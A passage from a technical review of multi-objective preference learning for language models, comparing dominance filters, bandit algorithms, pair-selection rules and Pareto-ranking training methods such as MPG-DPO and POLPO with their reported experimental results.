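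The filter may waste fewer queries than this, since the bound has to cover the worst case. Zhang and colleagues call the theory a supporting explanation of the filter and otherwise rely on experiments. The filter did remove responses in those experiments, which is slightly puzzling given how wide the bounds are. If the scored responses were spread evenly over all 768 features, the width for two dissimilar responses after 1,000 queries would be about 6 under the same settings, although no true margin can exceed 1. Real features probably vary along far fewer than 768 directions, which would narrow the bounds by leaving the regression much less to learn. A smaller σ would also narrow them, but Zhang and colleagues don't list their value for σ, though they do for λ, S and δ.

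For a short training run, an intermediate result in the theorem's proof is more useful than the theorem itself. As long as the confidence bounds hold, the filter never removes a response that is nondominated under the full learned cone. This holds from the first query, without the gap or coverage assumption. Early on, though, the guarantee may hold simply because the filter removes hardly anything.

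### When the cone is known in advance

Other researchers have studied the easier problem in which the developer knows the cone and only the scores are uncertain. They work with multi-armed bandits, in which each trial of an option from a fixed list returns a noisy result, here a score vector. The options might be language models that a developer tests on random questions, or eight candidate responses that a judge can score repeatedly.

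Ararat and Tekin show that some cones need more trials than others, and measure this with a number β that they call the ordering complexity. Suppose a two-dimensional cone has an angle of θ, and noise has pushed the difference between two options a distance h outside one edge. The shortest way back is at right angles to the edge and has length h. However, they measure gaps using only improvements, which are moves in directions inside the cone. In a narrow cone, these directions are all within θ of the edge, so the shortest such move back has length h/sin θ. The ordering complexity is the largest possible ratio of the second distance to the first. It equals 1/sin θ for angles up to 90 degrees, so a cone of 30 degrees has β = 2.

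In any number of dimensions, β equals 1 if the cone contains every pure gain. Adding the axis directions to a learned cone therefore also has a statistical advantage. Without them, a cone built from a few similar choices may be very narrow, and then even a small error in the scores can change which response dominates.

Ararat and Tekin accept an approximation of the nondominated set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned set must contain, for every nondominated option, an option that comes within a tolerance ε of it, and any dominated option in the set must be within ε of being nondominated. For K options, they prove that any method needs on the order of (Kβ²/ε²) log(1/δ) trials in the worst case. The exact bound uses one of two components of β, which equals β for all two-dimensional cones and for cones that contain every pure gain. A very simple method almost matches this bound.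 It tries every option equally often and applies the cone filter to the averages. The filter doesn't use confidence bounds because the number of trials already makes the averages accurate enough.

*Learning the Pareto Set Under Incomplete Preferences* (Karagözlü, Yıldırım and colleagues, 2024) presents PaVeBa, an algorithm that draws a ball around each option's average scores that contains the true scores with high probability. It discards an option if some rival would dominate it wherever the true scores lie within the two balls, and accepts an option once no rival could dominate it by ε or more. It stops testing discarded options, and continues testing an accepted option only if that might help to decide about another. The number of trials nearly matches Ararat and Tekin's lower bounds, even though the returned set must now include every nondominated option.

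Karagözlü and colleagues also measured how many trials PaVeBa needs for cones of different widths. They used two sets of designs, 206 for sorting hardware and 128 for disc brakes, each with two objectives.

| Cone angle | β | Sorting, ε = 0.1 | Sorting, ε = 0.01 | Brakes, ε = 0.1 | Brakes, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 1.41 | 655 | 10,101 | 305 | 2,045 |
| 90° | 1 | 379 | 2,594 | 168 | 309 |
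| 135° | 1 | 272 | 790 | 142 | 197 |

If the number of trials depended only on β², the 45-degree cone would need twice as many as the 90-degree cone, and the 90-degree and 135-degree cones would need the same number. At the looser tolerance, the 45-degree cone does need about twice as many. At the tighter one, the ratio is 3.9 for the sorting designs and 6.6 for the brakes, and the 135-degree cone always needs fewer trials than the 90-degree one. Karagözlü and colleagues fitted β² to the trial counts for the brakes over a wide range of angles and found a close match, but the table suggests that the gaps between options also matter.

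The worst-case theory also greatly overestimates the number of trials needed here. For the sorting designs with the 90-degree cone and ε = 0.1, PaVeBa's bound is about 5,400 trials per option, while the experiment used fewer than two. This is partly because Karagözlü and colleagues considered the standard balls overly conservative and shrank them by a factor of 16 for this test. The results were still fairly accurate. At ε = 0.01 on the same designs, accuracy was 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.87 for the simple equal-trials method with a similar number of trials. Shrinking the confidence widths in MPG-DPO might be similarly harmless, but the formal guarantee would no longer apply.

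A language model writes new responses to every prompt, so a method that learns about each response separately has to start again for each prompt. Gaussian processes avoid this by modeling similar options as having similar scores, so one trial also provides information about nearby options. In one of Karagözlü and colleagues' experiments, a variant of PaVeBa with Gaussian processes reached an accuracy of 0.95 on 500 chemical reaction designs with an average of 58 trials, leaving most of the designs untried. Korkmaz, Yıldırım and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Optimization with Gaussian Process Bandits*, add a guarantee for this kind of elimination with any cone given by a finite W, and report that their algorithm needs about 18 times fewer trials on average than the methods they compared it with.

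Ridge regression shares information in a similar way but makes the stricter assumption that scores are linear in the features. Both approaches depend on their model being right. *Vector Optimization with Gaussian Process Bandits* (2024) lists as a limitation that its guarantee requires the scores to follow a Gaussian process whose settings, such as how quickly the scores vary, the user already knows. A developer would have to check whether this holds for a judge's scores on free text.

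### Finding the whole set or just avoiding bad choices

All of these methods try to return the nondominated set, at least approximately. Das, Shukla and Basu (2025) go furthest in *FraPPE*. They object that elimination methods find only an approximation, and they require the exact set with a stated probability. After each trial, their algorithm searches for the possible true scores that are hardest to distinguish from its current estimates but would change the answer. It then tests the options that best separate the two cases, and stops when the evidence against every such alternative is strong enough. As the permitted error probability goes to zero, the number of trials approaches the theoretical minimum for the given cone.

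Das and colleagues tested FraPPE on data from a clinical trial of 20 Covid-19 booster vaccines with three measures of immune response. With a permitted error of 10%, FraPPE needed 3,523 trials on average, compared with 20,456 and 17,909 for two earlier algorithms. They took the figures for the earlier algorithms from the papers on those algorithms.

Identifying the exact set of undominated responses is hard when scores are close. B dominates A only because the two are equally safe. If A were even slightly safer, it would belong in the set, and no finite number of noisy scores can rule that out. With a tolerance of ε, a method can stop and keep A.

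If the aim is only to avoid dominated options, there is no need to know the whole set. Ma and colleagues take this approach in PrefUCB, which chooses one option per round. For each option and each row of W, it computes an upper confidence bound on the weighted score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If an option has had n trials with an average of s on that row, the bound at round t is the largest value q for which

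$$n\left(s\ln\frac{s}{q} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-q}\right) \le \ln t.$$

PrefUCB finds each option's lowest bound across the rows and picks the option whose lowest bound is highest. Options with few trials have high bounds, so they can still be picked, while a dominated option's bounds eventually fall on every row below those of the option that dominates it.

For each dominated option with gap Δ, the expected number of times PrefUCB chooses it is at most on the order of M log T/Δ², where M is the number of rows in W. The number of reward dimensions doesn't enter directly, so with seven scores, the bound is smaller for two rows than for seven. M appears because the proof adds up the chances of a misleading estimate on each row, which Ma and colleagues point out overcounts when the rows are nearly parallel. Their proof gives a slightly stronger bound than the theorem, with no term in which M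 multiplies both log T and 1/Δ². Its largest term for small gaps is 2 log T/Δ², or about 1,840 choices for a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, whatever the number of rows.

In a simulation with 10,000 rounds of feedback, PrefUCB chose among 42 language models with seven scores each. For a user who wanted speed and would give up some problem-solving ability, it picked a nondominated model 95% of the time, compared with 57% for a method that used only Pareto dominance. For three other kinds of user, PrefUCB's rate was 69% to 80%, while the Pareto method's stayed between 56% and 57%. These experiments gave PrefUCB the correct cone, which a developer who learns from a person's choices doesn't have.

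In the coding example, PrefUCB needs to find only a small part of the set. The lowest rescaled score on any row is 0.7 for B, 0.63 for D, 0.6 for C, 0.4 for A and 0.3 for E. PrefUCB would therefore settle on B and rarely choose D, although D is nondominated too. It would also avoid A, even though A's tie with B on safety violates an assumption of PrefUCB's guarantee. Like Theorem 1, that guarantee requires a clear lead on every row.

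MPG-DPO's theorem is also about avoiding dominated choices, but a comparison needs two responses, which should differ in a way that reveals a trade-off. The filter therefore keeps all the nondominated responses, provided its bounds hold, along with any dominated ones it can't yet rule out. A separate rule then has to pick two of the remaining responses.

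## Choosing the pair to ask about, and what experiments found

MPG-DPO asks one question per prompt. From the responses that survive the filter, Zhang and colleagues choose the two that the rows of W rank most strongly in opposite directions. For each pair, the rule finds the largest lead that the first response has on any row and the largest lead that the second has on any row. The smaller of these two leads is the pair's value:

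$$v(a,b) = \min\Big\{\max_k L_k(a,b),\ \max_k L_k(b,a)\Big\}$$

Here L_k(a, b) is the lower confidence bound on a's lead over b on row k. The person is asked about the pair with the highest value.

In the coding example, the confidence filter left A, B and D. The table gives the first response's lead over the second on each row, assuming the scores are known exactly. A minus sign means the second response leads.

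| Pair | Style | (2 × correctness + style) / 3 | Safety | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against D | −0.2 | 0.133 | −0.1 | 0.133 |
| A against D | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| A against B | −0.3 | −0.033 | 0 | 0 |

The user is therefore asked to choose between B and D, the only pair the exact cone filter left undecided. The selection rule also avoids comparing A with B, because A is not ahead of B on any row.

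The smaller lead matters because a large lead on only one side suggests a predictable answer. D leads A by 0.5 on style, the largest difference in the table, while A's largest lead over D is 0.1. If all admissible weight vectors that sum to 1 were equally likely, A would have an 8% chance of beating D, and B would have a 23% chance. AMPLe, which selects the question whose answer is hardest to predict, would also choose B and D if it started from that uniform distribution.

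The two rules can pick different pairs because MPG-DPO's rule depends on the size of the leads, not on how many weight vectors favour each side. With three rows, a pair with leads of 0.5 in both directions can split the weight vectors 25 to 75, and MPG-DPO would still pick it over a pair with leads of 0.1 that splits them evenly.

This preference for large differences is also why the rule needs the filter. Suppose three responses are scored on correctness and clarity, with P at (0.5, 0.1), Q at (0.6, 0.5) and R at (0.1, 0.6), and the filter uses plain Pareto dominance. Q dominates P, but the pair Q and R has a value of only 0.1, while the pair P and R has a value of 0.4 because R leads P by more on clarity. Without the filter, the person would compare P with R and never see Q, which they might like best.

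Uncertain scores lower a pair's value. If the confidence widths are far larger than any possible lead, as the earlier estimate of about 6 would imply, every value is negative and the rule picks the pair with the narrowest widths. Two responses with similar features have narrow widths, so the rule might pick near-duplicates early in training. Zhang and colleagues do not report the widths, so it is unclear how often this happened.

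### Results with three 7B models

Zhang and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2, each with about 7 billion parameters. MPG-DPO used eight candidates per prompt, scored on five dimensions. Every method used the same prompts and the same number of preference queries, and ran with three random seeds.

The main comparison includes plain online DPO and three other competing methods, XPO, APL and APL+MD. XPO adds a bonus for exploring responses that the initial model would rarely give. APL (active preference learning) picks pairs using the model's uncertainty and implied rewards, and APL+MD also accounts for uncertainty in the predicted scores.

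The table gives win rates in percent for Qwen2.5-7B. TL;DR compares the model's summaries with human-written ones, and Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult prompts.

| Method | TL;DR | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 63.38 | 59.03 | 54.68 |
| XPO | 63.82 | 59.14 | 54.74 |
| APL | 64.02 | 59.13 | 54.94 |
| APL+MD | 64.34 | 59.41 | 55.08 |
| **MPG-DPO** | **65.31** | **60.71** | **56.04** |
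| MPG-DPO without the filter | 64.04 | 58.88 | 54.74 |
| MPG-DPO with random pairs after filtering | 64.12 | 59.02 | 54.82 |
| MPG-DPO with a fixed Pareto cone | 64.43 | 59.23 | 55.02 |
| Largest predicted reward gap | 63.48 | 58.67 | 54.74 |

MPG-DPO beat the best rival by about one percentage point on each benchmark. It also came first with the other two models. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored 58.28% with Mistral, against 57.19% for APL+MD, and 57.73% with OLMo 2, against 56.88%. The standard deviations across seeds for Qwen2.5-7B were 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the lead is unlikely to come from a lucky seed. The lead is still small, at about ten of the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2.

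These figures compare models after the same number of questions, so they do not measure how many questions MPG-DPO would need to match plain online DPO. A developer paying for human comparisons would most like to know that number.

### The filter and the selection rule need each other

On AlpacaEval 2, removing either half of the procedure removed the whole gain. The model scored 58.88% without the filter and 59.02% with random pairs after filtering, compared with 59.03% for plain online DPO. The example with P, Q and R suggests why the rule does poorly without the filter. Choosing randomly among the responses that pass the filter can pick two that are nearly identical, or a pair like A and B that the cone has already ranked.

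Each half of the method did better on the other benchmarks. On TL;DR, each gained about 0.7 points over online DPO, compared with 1.9 for the full method. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 0.1 points or less, within the variation between seeds.

Fixing the cone to plain Pareto dominance gave 59.23% on AlpacaEval 2, so most of the 1.7-point gain on that benchmark depended on learning trade-offs. Zhang and colleagues also found that scoring more dimensions helped, as did larger candidate pools, with diminishing returns up to 16 responses. An intermediate cap on the rows of W worked best.

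The initial W came from comparisons that the simulated user labelled before training. Training progressed more slowly without these warm-up labels, but a moderate number was enough for good performance. Zhang and colleagues describe this step as offline pre-processing, which suggests that the equal query budgets don't include the warm-up labels. If so, MPG-DPO had more preference labels than plain online DPO. However, MPG-DPO also beat three other selection methods that used the same warm-up data, which makes it less likely that the extra labels explain its lead.

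The filter removed more responses as training went on, which could reflect either a better-informed cone or contradictory answers. The confidence widths also shrink as the judge scores more responses, which would raise the removal rate even if the cone stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues do not report a direct test, such as showing the simulated user some of the discarded responses beside the ones that beat them and counting how often it prefers the discarded one.

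### The simulated user

Kimi-K3 answered every comparison in place of a person, and it also wrote the scoring rubrics that Prometheus 2 applied. Because the five scores are based on Kimi-K3's own criteria, they should predict its choices better than those of someone who had not written the rubrics. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the benefit of extra dimensions may reflect how relevant the rubrics are to the preferences being learned.

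The same doubt applies to the test of a stronger scorer. When Kimi-K2.6 replaced Prometheus 2, MPG-DPO rose from 60.71% to 61.73% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 56.04% to 58.13% on Arena-Hard. APL+MD, which makes less use of the scores, gained only about 0.1 points on each. The new scores evidently help MPG-DPO, but Kimi-K2.6 is from the same family as the simulated user, Kimi-K3, so its scores may be more accurate or may just be closer to Kimi-K3's preferences.

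To test personalisation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the user with three other models in turn. Each one labelled the training pairs and judged the trained model. MPG-DPO had the highest average each time. With Qwen3.8-27B as the user, it led the best rival by 1.3 points on AlpacaEval 2, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it led by only 0.1, well within the variation between seeds. Zhang and colleagues do not report how a model trained on one user's choices scores when another user judges it, so the results don't show whether the model learned one user's trade-offs or learned to write answers that all these judges like.

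### Random pairs as a rival

Random selection is a surprisingly strong alternative to these methods. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026; not the AMPLe team) compared it with APL in online DPO. Its version of APL first picks the prompts on which the model is most uncertain what to write, then the response pairs whose implied DPO rewards differ most.

They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions. The table shows some of the harmlessness results as percentage win rates against the model before online training. Skywork is one of the reward models that Liu and colleagues trained.

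| Labels from | Model | Random pairs | APL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1 | 72.7 |
| Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9 | 61.5 |
| Skywork | Gemma-2B | 73.6 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5 | 65.1 |

Random pairs did better in five of the six rows, and by almost 19 points in one. APL also took about 20 times as long per cycle of querying and training, 181 seconds compared with 9. That overhead is hard to justify when a reward model supplies the labels. It matters less with human annotators, because collecting a batch of expert comparisons takes much more effort than three minutes of computing.

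Oh and colleagues suggest that fresh responses from the current model are already informative, and that a well-pretrained model needs little steering. The selection method may also be a problem, because a large gap in implied rewards means the model already ranks the two responses confidently. If the judge agrees with that ranking, training on the label with DPO changes the model little.

APL did help in one fragile case. When the safety reward model Beaver labelled the pairs, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points on standard ability benchmarks with random pairs and none with APL. The loss varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points. In one documented collapse, Gemma-2B's answers shrank from about 206 characters to none, even as its win rate rose above 70%. Zhang and colleagues evaluated their models with rewards and win rates and did not report ability benchmarks,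 so they could have missed a milder loss of ability.

The MPG-DPO experiments are consistent with what Oh and colleagues found about APL. With Qwen2.5-7B, APL scored 59.13% on AlpacaEval 2, against 59.03% for online DPO. With Kimi-K3 as the user and Prometheus 2 as the scorer, every alternative that Zhang and colleagues tried with this model ended within 0.4 points of online DPO on that benchmark, and only the full MPG-DPO did clearly better. One research group's result with simulated users is weak evidence against such a consistent pattern, and the small variation between seeds is also unusual. In the table above, the standard deviations across three seeds ranged from 1 to 5 points. The benchmarks differ, but with that much variation, a gain of 1.7 points would be hard to detect.

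### Clear-cut pairs and difficult pairs

Other researchers have found that they can save many labels by choosing pairs that a dominance filter would try to avoid. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) looks for pairs with one good response and one bad one. Its pipeline generates candidate responses with 30 open models and predicts the quality of each response, with an estimate of uncertainty. DeltaUCB, one of its two selection rules, then picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality, calculated as the upper bound for one response minus the lower bound for the other. The paper reports results equal to or better than those of standard datasets with as little as one sixth of the labels.

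The candidate pool may explain much of the difference from *Random Is Hard to Beat*. Answers from thirty models of different sizes vary widely in quality, so some pairs have large gaps, while eight answers from one model are more alike. When Zhang and colleagues chose the pair with the largest predicted reward gap from eight answers by one model, they got the worst AlpacaEval 2 result in their table, 58.67%.

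The choice of pair also depends on its purpose. A pair with one clearly better response can be a good training example, but asking a person about it yields little information because the answer is predictable. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used a language model to label pairs, so predictable questions cost little. A developer who pays people for labels would rather ask them about the unpredictable pairs and use the automated scores to label the clear-cut ones.

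However, the unpredictable pairs may be poor training examples. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured how hard each pair in a dataset was by training DPO models on one half of the data and computing their loss on the other half. Dropping the hardest pairs raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16% compared with ordinary DPO. Larger models did best with more of the hard pairs included: the best training set was the easiest 64% of the data for a 3-billion-parameter model and the easiest 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

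Gao and colleagues conclude that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. They tested whether wrong labels were to blame by reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, which did not help. This rules out labels that are mostly wrong, but the labels could still be close to random, since reversing random labels leaves them random.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, measured a pair's difficulty by the gap between the ratings that language models had given its two responses, with smaller gaps counting as more difficult. In their two datasets, about half of the pairs differed by less than one point. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 pairs, and the results got steadily worse as the gaps got smaller. One possible cause is that training on two similar responses can lower the probability of both, including the preferred one.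 Their remedy is to train with DPO on the easy pairs first, then train the model to imitate the preferred response in each difficult pair. In their experiments, this worked better than DPO alone. A developer who has paid for an answer to a close comparison could use it the same way.

Requiring a large rating gap can discard most of the usable pairs. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the required gap from one rating point to five cut the number of usable pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The preferred responses stayed about as good, but the average rating of the rejected ones fell from 3.70 to 0.92, so most of the remaining pairs set a good answer against a terrible one.

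Two responses may have similar overall ratings because they are nearly identical, or because each is much better than the other in a different way, and none of these studies separates the two cases. B and D are an example of the second. Each has three scores that total 2.3, so a rule that discards pairs with small gaps in the total would discard this one, although B passes three more tests than D. MPG-DPO's rule picks B and D but avoids near-identical responses, because it requires each response to have a large lead over the other in some dimension. Evidence that small rating gaps harm DPO is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle whether MPG-DPO's pairs train a model badly.

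### Asking about one quality at a time

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about conflicting qualities. Its method, OGC-DPO, replaces the question "which response is better?" with narrower ones, such as "which is safer?" or "which is more helpful?". It chooses the quality and the pair of responses together, and each answer uses one unit of the budget.

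OGC-DPO decides what to ask by multiplying two numbers. The first is the difference between two estimates of the probability that the first response wins, one implied by the model in training and the other predicted for the quality in question. If the two estimates agree, the model would probably learn nothing from the label. The second measures how much the expected update differs from the updates that earlier labels on the same quality provided.

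This calculation favours pairs on which qualities conflict. Suppose the first response has a predicted 80% chance of winning on helpfulness and a 20% chance on safety. The model in training has a single probability for the pair, which must differ from at least one of these by 30 percentage points or more. Conflicting pairs made up 50 to 60% of the pairs OGC-DPO selected on a dataset with two qualities, and 58 to 80% on one with five.

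Vu and colleagues tested three models on three datasets, with 1,800 labels each. When they excluded conflicting pairs and spent the same budget on other pairs, the average reward fell in all nine settings. This suggests that conflicting pairs are useful for training, at least when each label concerns a single quality. The result may not apply to MPG-DPO, where each label is one overall verdict that does not record why the winner won.

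OGC-DPO had the highest average reward in all nine settings, but the margins were often tiny. With Qwen3.5-9B, it scored 10.72 on the two-quality dataset, against 9.37 for random queries. On the five-quality dataset, the scores were 69.55 and 69.46, a difference smaller than either score's standard deviation. Random queries again beat older methods, with a higher average reward than ActiveDPO and APO, another active method, for all three models on the two-quality dataset.

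Some conflicts are still not worth asking about. Vu and colleagues compare two refusals to help with a phishing website, one of which also offers lawful advice. The reward models score the one with advice 16.87 points higher on helpfulness and 6.19 lower on harmlessness. They also describe two refusals to reveal a senator's home address. Differences in wording alone make one score 0.25 points higher on helpfulness and 2.69 lower on harmlessness. If each quality had its own row, MPG-DPO's rule would give the first pair a value of 6.19 and the second 0.25, correctly ranking the first pair as more worth asking about.

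But a third pair, a refusal and a response that supplies a supposed address, would score higher than either of the other pairs. The response with the address is 10.09 points more helpful than the refusal and 45.38 less harmless. Few developers would want to use a comparison on this pair or show it to an annotator. A safety floor applied before selection would remove it.

MPG-DPO and OGC-DPO use annotators for nearly opposite purposes. MPG-DPO uses machines to judge which response is clearer or more correct, and asks the user how much each quality matters. OGC-DPO asks annotators about the separate qualities and then combines them with equal weights, so it does not learn anyone's trade-offs. In its experiments, reward models supplied the labels. Asking people would make sense for qualities that machines judge badly. The accounting assumes that every label takes the same amount of work, but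 someone who has already read two long answers could probably judge all five qualities with much less than five times the work of judging one.

### Close calls, and who should label them

People may find the pairs that MPG-DPO selects unusually hard to judge, because each response has a real advantage. The annotators who compared long answers about documents agreed only moderately, for much the same reason. A language model can be far more consistent than people on close comparisons. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had two people compare 30 pairs in which one response used Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of five language-model judges chose it almost every time. The human sample is very small, but the result is a reason to doubt that Kimi-K3 judges close comparisons as a person would.

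When a user is unsure, a small difference between two comparisons can determine whether MPG-DPO uses the second answer or ignores it. Suppose the coding user is almost indifferent between B and D and picks B. Later they face the same exchange, 0.3 of correctness against 0.2 of style and 0.1 of safety, and pick the other side. MPG-DPO keeps both answers, which leaves only the weights that make the exchange neutral, and these describe the user well. But if the second exchange had involved giving up 0.33 of correctness instead of 0.3, no weights except zero would fit both answers and the cone's assumption that higher scores are never worse. MPG-DPO would then ignore the second answer and keep the cone learned from the first, however unsure the user was when they gave it. Showing some pairs twice would reveal such hesitation but would require extra comparisons.

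A developer can also divide the labelling between people and machines. Liu and colleagues gave language-model judges nearly the same guidelines as their human annotators, along with up to eight labelled pairs as examples and notes on how objective or controversial the task was. Such notes could help a developer decide which pairs need a person. Agreement among several automated judges can be misleading for this purpose. In the Markdown result, most of the judges agreed on the formatted answers, but people were split.

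The selection rule can also help decide whether to ask the user at all, because a pair with a value of zero or less has no confirmed disagreement between the rows. MPG-DPO does not use the value this way. It draws new responses if fewer than two survive the filter, and otherwise always asks about the best available pair. If the coding model had produced only A and B, the user would still have had to compare them, even though their earlier choices settle the answer. A developer could set a minimum value and skip any prompt where no pair reaches it. But this could reject every pair while the scores are still uncertain, so the developer would have to wait until the confidence widths have narrowed before applying the minimum.

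## Training a model directly on dominance relations

In the coding example, Pareto dominance settles two of the ten pairs, with B beating C and A beating E. The filter uses these results to avoid needless questions. A developer can also use them as training data, with B and A as the chosen responses and C and E as the rejected ones. The labels then come from the automated scorers, so no person has to compare the responses.

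### Ranking programs by the tests they pass

Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, apply this idea to tasks with several pass-or-fail checks, such as the unit tests for a program. They compare their method, Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO), mainly with GRPO. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt, makes those with above-average rewards more likely and makes the rest less likely. It needs a single reward for each response, so a developer has to combine the checks. Two options are an all-pass reward, which is 1 if a response passes every check and 0 otherwise, and a pass-rate reward, which is the share of checks it passes.

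Suppose three programs get these results on three tests:

| Program | Test results | All-pass reward | Pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.67 |
| y₂ | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.33 |
| y₃ | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.33 |

The all-pass reward gives GRPO no training signal because it is equal for all the responses. The pass-rate reward ranks y₁ above y₂, although y₂ passes a test that y₁ fails. Pareto dominance ranks only one pair, y₁ above y₃.

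POLPO trains the model to agree with that comparison and leaves the position of y₂ open. It gives each response a score s, which is the implicit reward from DPO. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists, turns these scores into a probability for every possible ranking. It fills the ranking from the top, and at each step picks one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to eˢ. Three of the six possible rankings place y₁ above y₃, with y₂ first, in the middle or last. Their probabilities add up to

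$$P(y_1 \text{ above } y_3) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_3}},$$

and the POLPO loss is minus the logarithm of this sum. The score of y₂ cancels out, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss for y₁ against y₃.

The two losses differ when several comparisons share a response. If y₁ beats both y₂ and y₃, it must rank first, which has probability 1/3 when all three scores are equal. Summing two DPO losses treats the comparisons as independent and gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. They aren't independent, because a ranking with y₁ above y₂ is more likely to have y₁ above y₃ too.

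Eight responses have 40,320 possible rankings, but a program can compute the total without listing them all by building it up from the 256 possible sets of responses not yet ranked. In the coding experiments, this added less than 0.1% to the training time.

### A failed check behind a high pass rate

For a controlled test, Yamashita and colleagues used FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise. A correct program returns "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and any other number unchanged. The learner was a small table of probabilities instead of a language model. It filled in three branches of a program by choosing a divisor from 2 to 60 and one of the three words for each. Each number from 1 to 60 served as a check on the program. Only two of the roughly 5.5 million possible combinations are correct.

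Each run generated 512,000 programs in groups of eight. For each of three pairs of divisors, the table shows how many of five runs reached a 0.9 probability of writing a fully correct program.

| Training signal | 3 and 5 | 3 and 7 | 3 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all-pass reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, pass-rate reward | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| POLPO, ranking by pass rate | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| POLPO, Pareto dominance | 5 | 5 | 5 |

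With Pareto dominance, POLPO needed about 96,000 to 100,000 programs on average. The all-pass reward gives no signal until the learner happens to write a correct program, which at the starting probabilities would take about 2.8 million attempts. The all-pass reward works when the search is easier. With divisors only up to 15, GRPO reached 0.9 in all five runs after about 131,000 programs, compared with 82,000 for POLPO.

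When the divisors are 3 and 11, 33 is the only multiple of both up to 60. After 153,600 programs, GRPO with the pass-rate reward passed 98.07% of the checks on average but had only a 0.03% chance of handling 33 correctly. POLPO had a 99.28% chance.

The number of checks that different programs pass may explain why. A program that tests for 3 and then for 11, with no working branch for 33, passes 59 of the 60 checks. Another program starts with a branch for 33 and then tests for 3, but has no branch for 11. It gets 11, 22, 44 and 55 wrong, so it passes 56 checks. The pass-rate reward favours the first program, so training moves the learner away from programs that handle 33. The two programs are incomparable under Pareto dominance, so POLPO doesn't push the learner from one towards the other.

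### Results with language models

Yamashita and colleagues then trained language models on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each, and on the introductory problems of APPS, which resemble those in programming competitions. The table shows the percentage of problems for which a model's program passed every test.

| Training | MBPP, Qwen3-0.6B | MBPP, Qwen3-4B | APPS, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B |
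|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 62.4 | 20.5 |
| GRPO, all-pass reward | 41.5 | 66.5 | 23.6 |
| GRPO, pass-rate reward | 42.5 | 66.6 | 23.3 |
| DPO on dominance pairs | 39.7 | 66.3 | 21.7 |
| POLPO, ranking by pass rate | 42.0 | 67.4 | – |
| **POLPO, Pareto dominance** | **44.7** | **67.9** | **25.9** |

POLPO came first each time, but its lead is small for the 4B model. Across three seeds, the standard deviation was 0.8 points for POLPO and 2.1 for the version that ranks by pass rate, so a gap of half a point is weak evidence of a real difference. The two versions also had few chances to differ, because pass rate and Pareto dominance can rank programs differently only when two programs each pass a test that the other fails. This happened in at most about 3% of the 4B model's groups. The APPS results and those of a third experiment each come from a single seed. In the third experiment, POLPO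 tied with all-pass GRPO on the HumanEval benchmark and beat it by three problems out of 164 on a version with more tests.

Ordinary DPO on the same dominance pairs did worse than GRPO on all the coding benchmarks, so the pairs alone don't explain POLPO's gains. Yamashita and colleagues also tested two hybrids, one that kept only Pareto dominance and one that kept only the joint loss. Neither beat GRPO, and they conclude that POLPO needs both. However, both hybrids used learning rates chosen for GRPO, which were 2.5 to 5 times lower than POLPO's, so they might have done better with more suitable rates.

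The joint loss mattered less for following instructions, where the dominance pairs account for almost all of POLPO's gain over GRPO. On prompts with up to five checkable constraints, the 4B model satisfied all of them 61.3% of the time after POLPO, 61.0% after DPO on dominance pairs and 57.1% after GRPO with the pass-rate reward.

In another experiment, a 0.6B model had to solve mathematical problems while obeying constraints on its writing. With the model's thinking mode off, POLPO training produced the most answers that were both correct and compliant, 21.4% against 20.2% for all-pass GRPO. But the POLPO-trained model solved fewer of the problems, 26.9% against 31.4%. POLPO treats correctness as one check among several, so a developer who cares mostly about the mathematics might prefer GRPO.

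POLPO can't learn from a group in which no response dominates another. In both the coding and the instruction experiments, only about 1% of groups had differing results but no dominance, fewer than the survival rates for independent scores would suggest. This is probably because a response that passes any check dominates one that fails them all. Groups with identical results were much more common, and their share grew as the models improved, rising from 52% to 85% for the prompts with up to five constraints.

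### Responses that a conflict filter removes

Xu and colleagues developed Group Pareto-Dominance Policy Optimization (GPDPO) to use responses that an earlier method, GD²PO, discards. GD²PO compares each response with the group's average on every reward. If a response is above average on one reward and below average on another, GD²PO leaves it out of the update because the two rewards conflict.

In the coding example, the averages are 0.76 for correctness, 0.58 for style and 0.76 for safety. Only B is above average on all three, and no answer is below average on all three, so GD²PO would train on B alone. It would drop A, C, D and E, even though A is the best choice for someone who needs working code tonight, A beats E, and B beats C.

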